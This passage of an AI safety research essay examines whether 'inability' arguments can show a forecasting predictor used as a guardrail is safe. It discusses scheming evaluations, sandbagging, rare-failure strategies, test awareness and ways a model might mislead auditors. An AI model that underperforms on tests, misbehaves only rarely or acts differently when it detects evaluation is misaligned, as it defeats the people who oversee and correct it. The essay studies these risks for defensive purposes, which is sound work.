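Six months later, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven, and one of the four separate tests of concealment, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Three out of eleven is hard to interpret, because even if the tests were a random sample of the situations that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate would run from 6% to 61%. Google DeepMind counts the result as below its critical level, but says that it has no explicit criteria for accepting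 risk in this area, which it calls exploratory. So it is unclear what score would have defeated the argument.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the model card for what was then its most advanced model for complex tasks. The November scores don't measure that model. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026 on its *Frontier safety* page, lists stealth and situational awareness as a "Tracked Capability Level", separately from the critical levels for AI research.

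*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* adds evidence from a different sort of test, in which Gemini models were given simulated jobs. They misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% in one version of the set-up. Gemini 3 models produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. Some models also correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, and usually behaved more safely when they did. This is a form of situational awareness that matters a great deal to anyone relying on test results, whatever the models score on the eleven challenges.

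### The outside review

Barrett and colleagues had a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months, with little input from Google DeepMind. They praise the case for stating its own weak points and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Their most damaging objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated two billion dollars or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the firm let one bad change through a privileged channel, and nobody was hiding anything.

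The Knight Capital loss was less than the billion dollars at which the reviewers' definition of severe harm starts, so the argument rests mainly on CrowdStrike. Both incidents were also accidents, and Phuong and colleagues could reply that a model trying to do this on purpose would first have to get its change past people who might suspect it. But if a careless engineer can get such a change past ordinary checks, a malicious one probably can too, even if they are far from the best in the world at stealth. For the company with the guardrail, this is close to the worst case in the previous section, where a single wrong approval is enough.

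Barrett and colleagues then built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. In the one most relevant here, they argue that Phuong and colleagues did not show that the model was trying its best, tested only a narrow range of situational awareness, and tested the model without the instructions, memory, tools and retrieved documents that a model has in use. Barrett and colleagues drew up a plausible deployed system with eleven components and concluded that the evaluations covered one of them. The other ten could give the model information it would otherwise have to work out. For example, a guardrail with a log of past queries in its input could learn from the log that auditors check payments on Mondays, even if it had failed every test of working this out for itself.

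Barrett and colleagues found that the situational-awareness results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours in the tests, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use.

Another counter-case concerns the reliance on human oversight. Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their firms, and would stop a similar AI. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems act faster, produce more than people can read and can all make the same mistake at once, while human supervisors get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine. They also point out that an argument from inability shouldn't need human oversight, so a case that depends on supervisors catching clumsy sabotage is partly a control argument. The same would be true of the company's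 safety team's case if it counted on auditors, because the team would have shown only that the predictor can't fool these auditors while they are paying attention.

The last objection is that no amount of product testing justifies a high-stakes deployment without evidence about how the developer works. Aviation and nuclear regulators require both kinds of evidence. The objection seems right, but it applies to every kind of safety argument.

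### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose the safety team gives its fine-tuned copy 100 attempts to get a dangerous action past the auditors, and every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the team can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. In general, n straight failures give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

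The company's guardrail will answer a million queries in 100 days, and a 3% bound is too weak to be useful at that volume. If one success is enough for catastrophe and each query has probability p of success, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Keeping it under 1% requires p to be about 1 in 100 million. Setting 3/n equal to this value of p gives n = 300 million clean trials. The table shows the worst case that is still possible after each number of clean trials.

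| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on success per use | Chance of at least one success in a million uses, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

The requirement is much easier to meet if the harm needs many wrong approvals. If it takes 100 out of the million, and the errors are independent, the chance of harm stays under 1% as long as p is below about 1 in 13,000, which roughly 38,000 clean trials would establish. But this no longer holds if each answer covers more decisions or if one hidden goal produces all the errors.

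Running 300 million trials on a predictor would cost $3 million at one cent per query, but an auditor would also have to judge each attempt to mislead one. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 million hours, or about 25,000 years of full-time work. An automatic judge would be faster, but the trials would then show only that the predictor can't mislead that judge.

The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which more money would not ensure. If the team has 100 test questions and runs each one three million times, it learns a lot about those 100 questions but very little about any others. Adversaries don't pick queries at random either. A user who wants a dangerous order approved will try different wordings until one works, and an input that comes up once in a billion ordinary queries could be the first thing they try.

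The predictor may also choose to misbehave only rarely. Balesni and colleagues describe a "rare failure" strategy, in which a system exploits only 1 in 10,000 of its real opportunities to misbehave. A thousand trials would have a 90% chance of missing this, but over a million opportunities the system would misbehave about 100 times. They present this as a problem for tests that wait to see whether a system misbehaves. Fine-tuning a copy to succeed is meant to avoid the problem by testing what the system can do, but this works only if fine-tuning brings out the ability.

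There is also a limit to what more trials can show. Suppose the team is 98% sure that its proxy task is necessary for the harm, and thinks the predictor has a 50% chance of being dangerous if the task isn't necessary. That alone leaves a 1% chance that the predictor is dangerous, even after infinitely many failures. After a few hundred trials, the team's time is better spent on the proxy task.

### Margins of safety

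Since repeated trials can't establish a rate as low as 1 in 100 million, the team needs evidence that the dangerous task is far beyond the predictor's abilities. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety, and they suggest measuring it with easier versions of the task or with its component steps. A model that can barely find a known weakness when someone points to the right file is far from able to run an attack alone, and evaluators can see this without testing the full attack.

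A hypothetical example shows how much this can reduce testing. Suppose the team ranks ways of misleading an auditor by level of difficulty. At the lowest levels, the auditor is a student in a hurry, and the predictor sees the checklist in advance. At the highest levels, the auditors are specialists who suspect the predictor. The predictor succeeds half the time at level two, and each further level divides its odds of success by ten. The dangerous task is at level ten, so the odds there are 1 in 100 million. A few hundred trials at the lower levels could support an estimate that would otherwise take 300 million trials.

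However, this result depends entirely on the extrapolation. If each rung divides the odds by five instead of ten, the chance on the tenth rung is about 1 in 390,000, and at least one success in a million uses is 92% likely. A few hundred trials near the bottom might not be enough to distinguish these two cases, and the team can't check the top of the ladder directly. So it should want a margin large enough to hold even if the curve is much flatter than it looks.

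Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results for Gemini 3 Pro show a thin margin. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. The newer result alone is compatible with a success rate of up to 21%. The older result shows that the model has nearly mastered the next level down, which a developer would miss by looking only at the newer set. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. It also says that it includes a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and threat models, and that it treats a model as possibly critical if it can't rule this out.

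A ladder of increasingly difficult tests is harder to build for the guardrail, because difficulty depends on how good the auditors are, and the company can't rank auditors as neatly as a tester can rank software weaknesses. The predictor is supposed to be good at judging risk, so there is no margin to find for that skill. Where there is a margin, it has to outlast developers' improvements, and it can shrink quickly.

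### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think the whole approach is mistaken. A success proves that a system can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound on its ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the best out of it. Better prompts, tools or training might turn the failure into a success. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software weaknesses in an early benchmark, and 71% once other researchers gave it better supporting code. They add that a system which narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may pick up the missing skill from examples in its input, which would undermine a small margin built from component tasks.

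The objection is logically correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody has run every possible prompt on GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, yet Clymer and colleagues are surely right that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their conclusion is reasonable because GPT-2 is far from having dangerous abilities, and we have some idea of how much better prompts and tools tend to help. An increase from 5% to 71% on a benchmark is alarming if the danger starts at 50%, but it would matter far less if the benchmark tested abilities well short of anything dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own", so it could still be strong evidence when combined with other information.

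Barnett and Thiergart concede that failed tests can be informative about misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need to know only what an attacker could get out of a system, not everything it could do. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators might be better because they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. But this advantage lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secret, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are good enough to outdo every attacker. Outdoing a government with its own experts would be harder still.

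The reply is weaker for a hidden goal, because then the predictor decides how to use its abilities and nobody knows how well it can use them. Suppose the safety team starts with a 20% chance that the predictor is able to mislead its auditors. If an able predictor would fail the test only 10% of the time, and an unable one always fails, a failed test lowers that chance to 2.4%. If an able predictor would deliberately fail 90% of the time, the same result lowers it only to 18%. To learn more from a failed test, the team needs either a way to make the predictor show any ability it has or some reason to trust its goals.

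## Why tests understate what a predictor can do

Since better prompts, tools or training can turn a failed test into a success, an inability claim has to hold for the best performance that anyone could bring out while the system is in use. If m is the measured ability, g the elicitation gap and d the level at which harm becomes possible, the claim requires

m + g < d.

The margin of safety, d − m, has to be larger than the gap.

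Testers can measure m, and they choose d by working out how the harm would happen. They have to estimate g from how much later efforts raised the scores of similar systems, because measuring it would take better elicitation than they have. The danger level is often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition, so nobody could check whether the inequality held.

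Tests can also overstate what a predictor can do. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can understate an ability, but that elicitation can also overfit. Testers who tune their prompts to one set of questions may get a score that the system wouldn't repeat on new ones. For an inability claim, overstating the ability is the safer mistake because it causes false alarms rather than false reassurance.

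### How a small gap overturns a pass

In the previous section, the safety team used a ladder of ways to mislead an auditor and had a margin of eight levels, each of which divided the predictor's odds of success by ten. That left a chance of about 1% that the predictor would succeed at least once in a million uses. Suppose someone finds a prompt that lets the predictor perform at each level as well as it used to perform one level lower. The chance rises to about 10%. If the improvement is worth two levels, the chance is 63%. The team needed all eight levels to get the risk down to 1%, so its margin left no room for a gap between the predictor's tested and actual ability.

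Small shortfalls in a test can combine into a large gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) considers a test with nine features that each affect the score, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode. If each feature brings out 95% of what it could, the test captures 63% of the system's ability, and at 90% each it captures only 39%.

Suppose the safety team sets the danger level at getting 50% of planted dangerous changes past the auditors, and the predictor manages 30%. With nine shortfalls of 5%, the best achievable score is 48%, just under the danger level, so the inability claim holds. With nine shortfalls of 10%, the best achievable score is 77%, and the claim fails. The team would struggle to tell these two cases apart, because nobody can look at a prompt and see whether it is 90% or 95% as good as the best one. The calculation assumes that the shortfalls are independent,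 but Gringras and Salahshoor note that one feature can make up for another, so the real gap could be smaller.

Published failures may also come from outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor audited more than 18,000 academic papers that evaluate language models, and the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Only 21.2% of the papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was turned on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A safety case that cites such a paper as evidence of what AI can't do may only show what an old model couldn't do on its default settings.

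### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Better prompts, tool use and scaffolds can improve a finished model a great deal. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed such techniques and estimated that most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. The models they studied are long out of date, so more recent measurements are a better guide.

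METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports the combined effect of changing prompts and scaffolds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reused a benchmark in which models rewrite small programs to run faster on AI chips. In the original tests, the models' best attempts ran on average 1.05 times as fast as the starting programs. Anyone who had seen only that figure would have thought the models nearly useless for this work. With about four weeks of one engineer's time, METR got a figure of 1.81 from three of the same models.

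METR credits the improvement mainly to the scaffold and better prompts. But it also removed flawed tasks, added new ones and made many more attempts at each, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from prompting alone. The programs were still getting faster after 200 to 300 attempts per task, which suggests that 1.81 wasn't the limit either.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, better isolates the effect of scaffolds. The institute used SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to compare the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents from outside developers. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since shrunk, but the institute can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy to show their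 effect.

Some evidence suggests that the gap from scaffolds can also be close to zero. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with two products that Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models. It compares them by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Anthropic's product than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in OpenAI's product in only 14.5%.

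METR's comparison is good news for testers, but it covered only working scaffolds, so it doesn't show that a model does equally well without one. It also covered only software engineering, where companies have a strong commercial reason to find the best scaffolds and evaluators can copy what works. Nobody has put comparable effort into getting a forecasting model to mislead auditors, so a team running the first such test should probably expect a gap more like the one METR found with the chip programs.

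### Computing time per answer

Most tests limit how many tokens (words and word fragments) a model can read and write. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that when this limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models it tested went from completing cyber tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time to completing tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. In one exercise that would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

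Low token limits affect the longest tasks most. The institute found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. The tasks that matter most to an inability claim are usually long, so a limit chosen to keep tests affordable can cause failures on the same tasks the developer hopes the agent will fail.

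This part of the gap is cheap to close. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

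The institute illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. These figures are invented, but the institute thinks such a shift is possible. They imply that the success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If the danger level were 20%, the model would pass the 2-million-token test by 15 points, but three doublings would take it past the danger level.

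More computing time doesn't help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens on its software tasks, the model's time horizon barely changed. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that extra time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. If so, this part of the gap would be large for a predictor that helps write code and smaller for a guardrail, because a predictor trying to get an auditor to accept a false estimate gets no feedback until the auditor responds.

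Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A team that measured the gap on last year's predictor and applied that figure to this year's would probably underestimate the gap.

### Knowing how without having learned to do

Each of these measurements comes from an assistant or agent that developers had already trained to follow instructions. The gap may be larger for a predictor, because nobody trained it to act. A plain language model told to find the weakness in a server may continue with three more exercises in the same style, since lists of exercises are common on the web. The model may well be able to produce the answer, but it hasn't learned to respond to an instruction with one.

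The mismatch is even greater for a system like LawZero's Predictor, which outputs only probabilities. It would score zero on a standard hacking test because it can't type commands. But without any change to the predictor, another program could use it to rank 20 possible commands at each step by how likely they are to work, then run the top one. If the attack takes ten steps and the predictor ranks the right command first 95% of the time, the program would complete the attack about 60% of the time.

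Evaluators probably see most of what a predictor can do at forecasting, the task it was built for, but they may see very little of its ability to act. Its low scores come mainly from tests of action, so an inability argument tends to rely on the scores that most understate what the predictor can do.

A predictor's lack of training in taking actions does give some protection. A casual user is unlikely to turn a system that outputs probabilities into a competent agent with a clever prompt. Someone able to retrain the predictor might come much closer, and evaluators can find out how close by fine-tuning a copy.

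### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one

In its work on chip programs, METR ran an experiment of this kind. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions its agents had found, then tested it on 14 harder tasks. Fine-tuning closed almost all of the performance gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer model. METR cautions that the sample is small.

Perhaps GPT-4o could already write fast programs and the solutions only brought out that ability, in which case its earlier score understated what it could do. Or perhaps it learned something new from the solutions, some of which came from other models. Then the earlier score was accurate, and METR had built a more capable model.

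Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that whether training elicits a capability or creates one depends on whether the model could already produce the behaviour within realistic limits on attempts and computing time. They call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. They count training that makes these behaviours more frequent as elicitation, and training that adds to the set as creation. They reject the common view that training on demonstrations only brings out old abilities while reinforcement learning discovers new ones.

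The realistic limits are necessary because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense it could write a perfect attack plan by luck. Li and Liu describe four situations, and the last column of the table below applies them to a fine-tuned copy that succeeds at a dangerous task.

| Before fine-tuning | What produces the improvement | What the copy's success means for the inability claim |
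|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds regularly | Training makes success steadier | The original already had the ability, so the claim is false |
| The model succeeds in a few attempts out of many | Training makes the rare successes common | The claim is false for anyone who can make many attempts |
| Success needs a chain of unlikely steps | Search, tools or feedback on each step carry the model through | The original probably couldn't succeed alone, but might with the same help |
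| The model cannot reach the behaviour | New information or a different learning process | The claim was true of the original, but not of the retrained model |

The improvement in the second row can be dramatic enough to be mistaken for a new ability, even though the original model could already produce successful answers. In Li and Liu's analysis of reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model, training raises the log-odds of a successful answer a over an ordinary answer b by (R_a − R_b)/β, where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, its log-odds of success are about −6.9. Increasing them by 5 brings the success rate to 13%, and increasing them by 10 brings it to 96%.

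Before fine-tuning anything, the safety team could check for the ability by letting the original predictor make 5,000 attempts. If the predictor succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one success. A success would show that the ability was already there. Finding none would be less conclusive, because the predictor might succeed less often than that, or the ability might depend on steps that random attempts seldom combine.

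Li and Liu offer no experiments, and they say accessible support has no single agreed measure. But whether fine-tuning reveals abilities or creates them matters to an inability claim mainly when the fine-tuned copy succeeds. If fine-tuning reveals them, the success refutes the claim. If it creates them, the original may still be harmless as long as its weights stay fixed, since a predictor with a hidden goal can't use a skill it doesn't have. The claim would still fail to rule out misuse by anyone who can fine-tune the predictor, such as someone who steals the weights or a customer of a fine-tuning service.

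A developer whose model has failed such a test has an interest in saying that the testers created the ability. In doubtful cases, it seems right to assume the model already had the ability unless the developer proves otherwise.

When the fine-tuned copy fails, fine-tuning has neither brought out the ability nor taught it, which is better evidence of inability than a failure with prompts alone. The strength of that evidence depends on the demonstrations. Li and Liu point out that training on examples that contain no instance of the target behaviour gives the model no signal to find it. A team that fine-tunes on a thousand clumsy deceptions might only show that the predictor can learn to deceive clumsily.

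### A predictor that does not cooperate with its tests

So far we have assumed that the predictor does its best in whatever set-up the testers chose. The inability argument can't rely on this assumption, because a predictor with a hidden goal might fail tests on purpose.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. A sandbagging model has the ability but strategically holds it back in some contexts. Gaps from prompts or token limits arise because testers don't know how to get better results or are saving compute, and these gaps shrink as testers try harder. Sandbagging can hide an ability entirely, and better prompts may not reveal it.

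There is little evidence that models would deliberately underperform on tests of their own accord. The UK AI Security Institute found that models released up to October 2025 could sometimes underperform when told to, but it had seen no evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with early claims about language in apes, examines experiments on deliberate underperformance. In one, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers to certain questions. In another, they gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50% would prevent its release, and its performance fell.

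These experiments provide little evidence of whether models have such goals, since the researchers supplied the reason for underperforming. But in the inability argument we already grant the goal for the sake of argument, so what matters is whether a model with a reason to score low can do so, and the experiments suggest that some models can.

### Recovering an ability that a model withholds

The best-supported remedy is to train the model on demonstrations of the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Marks, Cundy and Bloom, 2025) reports a contest between two teams. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the withheld ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance.

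A single example could hardly have taught the models the skill, so it seems clearly to have elicited ability they already had. It also raised the scores of some honest models, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to detect, because a rising score no longer proves that a model was holding back. To support an inability claim, though, evaluators need the highest score the model can reach, whatever the reason its first score was low. The honest models' improvement shows that ordinary elicitation had missed some ability too.

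Other researchers have recovered withheld abilities by intervening in a network's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that disabling certain components restored suppressed performance, with little loss of accuracy when models answered honestly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that another intervention worked as well as fine-tuning in eleven models trained to withhold an ability. These methods could help check the results of fine-tuning, since they don't rely on the same demonstrations.

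All these results come from models that researchers built to underperform. Their underperformance is a specific behaviour that somebody added, perhaps recently, and a little training may be enough to undo it. Underperformance that serves a long-standing goal could be harder to remove, and nobody has an example to test. Even among these artificial cases, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* found that a correction fitted to models told to underperform did not carry over to models trained to underperform, or vice versa.

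The limits of human demonstrations also matter more when a model may be holding back. If a predictor could mislead auditors better than any person can, it might match the level of the human demonstrations and hide the rest of its ability.

The strength of a failed test as evidence of inability depends heavily on how well the remedy works. In the earlier example, a failed test lowered the chance that the predictor could mislead auditors only from 20% to 18%, because an able one would usually fail on purpose. Suppose the team now fine-tunes a copy on demonstrations before testing it. If this makes 95% of able predictors show the ability, a failure lowers the chance to 1.2%. If it works on only half of them, the chance after a failure is still 11%. The experiments with artificial models support a rate near 95%, but the team doesn't know which rate applies to a predictor with a hidden goal of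 its own.

### Awareness of being tested

To deliberately perform worse in tests than elsewhere, a system has to detect when it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, reported that during one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A rough calculation shows why the rise matters. Suppose a predictor could get 60% of planted dangerous changes past the auditors, testers count a score of 50% or more as dangerous, and the predictor deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of the test questions, it scores about 59% and the testers see the danger. If it recognises 20.6%, it scores just under 48% and passes. If it recognises 90%, it scores 6%, and the testers would think the margin of safety was very large.

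The OpenAI figures don't show that the model was doing anything like this. A model can recognise a test without trying to influence the result, and testers at least have a warning when its reasoning mentions the test. The run was also experimental, so other models may not show the same rise. But even without deception, if a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, as some Gemini models did, the results overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

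To spot a test, a predictor only has to forecast how likely it is that a query came from an evaluator. A question that shows a false risk estimate and asks whether an auditor would object is easy to spot, since few ordinary users would ask it. The team could draw its test questions from real guardrail traffic, but dangerous actions are rare there, so a test with enough of them to be useful may still stand out.

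### Why weak systems are easier to trust

However, strategic underperformance is itself an ability. The predictor would have to recognise the test, work out what its testers would do with a high score, and give wrong answers that look like honest mistakes across many different tests. A weak system such as GPT-2 can't do this, whatever goals it has, so testers can take its failures more or less at face value.

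The reply works for weak systems, but some models already have some of the abilities those systems lack. Models that can underperform on request have at least part of what strategic underperformance requires, and the OpenAI run suggests that models can get better at recognizing tests during training. A developer could still object that no model has been seen to underperform strategically without being given a reason. That may well be true, but it is a claim about models' goals, so it belongs to the no-goals argument.

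A developer might try to defend the reply by testing for the ability to underperform, but a system with this ability could also hide it. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that its predictor can underperform strategically, and expects a predictor with this ability to conceal it 90% of the time. If the predictor fails the test, the chance falls only to 28%, and a second test of the same kind would be no more informative.

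Training records partly solve this problem, because a predictor's accuracy is harder to fake in training than in a later test. Poor forecasts during training would lower its score, and the next update would push it toward better ones. A predictor that was bad at forecasting people throughout its training is therefore fairly unlikely to be able to outwit its testers. But a developer who trains a predictor successfully will have records of it forecasting people well, and the skill it uses to forecast customers and voters also lets it forecast evaluators.

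Whether tests give a warning depends on the order in which abilities arrive. If a predictor acquires a dangerous ability while it is still too weak to hide it, the developer gets a warning from the tests. If it learns to underperform on tests first, the dangerous ability could arrive later without any change in the scores. For an agent, there is some hope that the warning comes first, because many of the dangerous tasks require long sequences of skilled actions. A predictor used as a guardrail needs far fewer such skills, and the ones it does need are close to those it would use to recognise a test.

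## Abilities that grow with predictive accuracy

Training a predictor to be accurate directly improves some of the abilities it must lack for an inability argument to hold. Its developers therefore have less reason than developers of most AI systems to hope that training won't produce dangerous abilities.

Suppose a company uses a predictor as a guardrail. It checks 10,000 proposed actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and blocks any whose risk it puts at 1% or more. If the predictor can't tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, it is most accurate when it gives every action the average risk of 0.1%, so all ten get through. A useful guardrail has to rate the dangerous actions higher, which takes some understanding of how each could lead to harm. A predictor with a hidden goal would need the same understanding to choose which dangerous actions to let through. If a test showed that the predictor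 lacked this understanding, the company would have evidence that it was safe but no reason to keep it as a guardrail.

LawZero's Predictor must also learn to forecast the effects of its own released answers. To teach it this, Bengio and colleagues (2026) suggest setting up small situations in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the training data. A Predictor that couldn't foresee the effects of its answers would therefore fail to meet its specification.

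In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would make their system both safer and more accurate by bringing its answers closer to the single best solution of its training problem. More computing power weakens an inability argument, however, so a developer who wants to use both arguments should expect to lose the inability argument at about the time the other is supposed to become convincing.

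### "It lacks the knowledge"

The best public evidence of predictors' knowledge of the world comes from forecasting contests, since nobody can look up the answers in advance. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in such contests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

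ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, from Cassi AI, the p-value is 0.41, meaning a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The same system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

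A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are really dataset questions, unlike the novel problems that decision-makers bring to Good Judgment. These complaints are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with age and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

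The more important objection for an inability argument is that the systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. A system that repeats the market's price can be accurate without knowing how the events it predicts come about. But no market prices whether a particular payment is part of a fraud, so a guardrail can't become accurate by copying.

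On 5 September 2026, an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, but says AI forecasters are now close to human level. It credits their progress mainly to the amount of research they can do. A model can do work in half an hour that would take the author a week. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

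With this kind of research, a predictor's knowledge includes whatever it can look up, so a test without a search tool could miss much of it. Evaluators can no longer plausibly make the general claim that a broad predictor at the 2026 frontier knows too little about the world to be dangerous. They could still show that it lacks a particular secret, such as the dates of next month's audits, and forecasting contests don't test expertise in weapons.

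Forecasting accuracy may level off, because some events are close to random. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and film revenues. The essay still puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. A ceiling on accuracy would support the inability argument only if it lay below the level at which harm becomes possible, and the sports results give no evidence that it does.

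### "It cannot foresee what its answers will cause"

Forecasting an event is easier than forecasting how the forecast itself would change the event. Suppose a predictor publishes high failure forecasts only for banks with bad accounts, and nobody reads them. Banks with high forecasts fail more often, but the forecasts cause none of the failures. A predictor that estimated its influence from this correlation alone would greatly overestimate it.

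AI systems have been weaker at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a test from about a year earlier in which the systems did significantly worse on these questions and seemed to misunderstand what they meant. The experts thought that AI systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

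Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. If a crash is more likely when a particular candidate wins, for example, a bad economy could be both deciding the election and causing the crash. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible remedy: the system forecasts every combination of the other relevant factors, then compares cases that differ only in the election result. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. No study has shown how well this works in practice. The institute is testing causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

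Researchers also disagree about how well language models predict the results of experiments on people, which is close to predicting how people will react to an answer. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites "Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments", which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a model can produce answers that look like real people's without being able to tell how a change would affect people.

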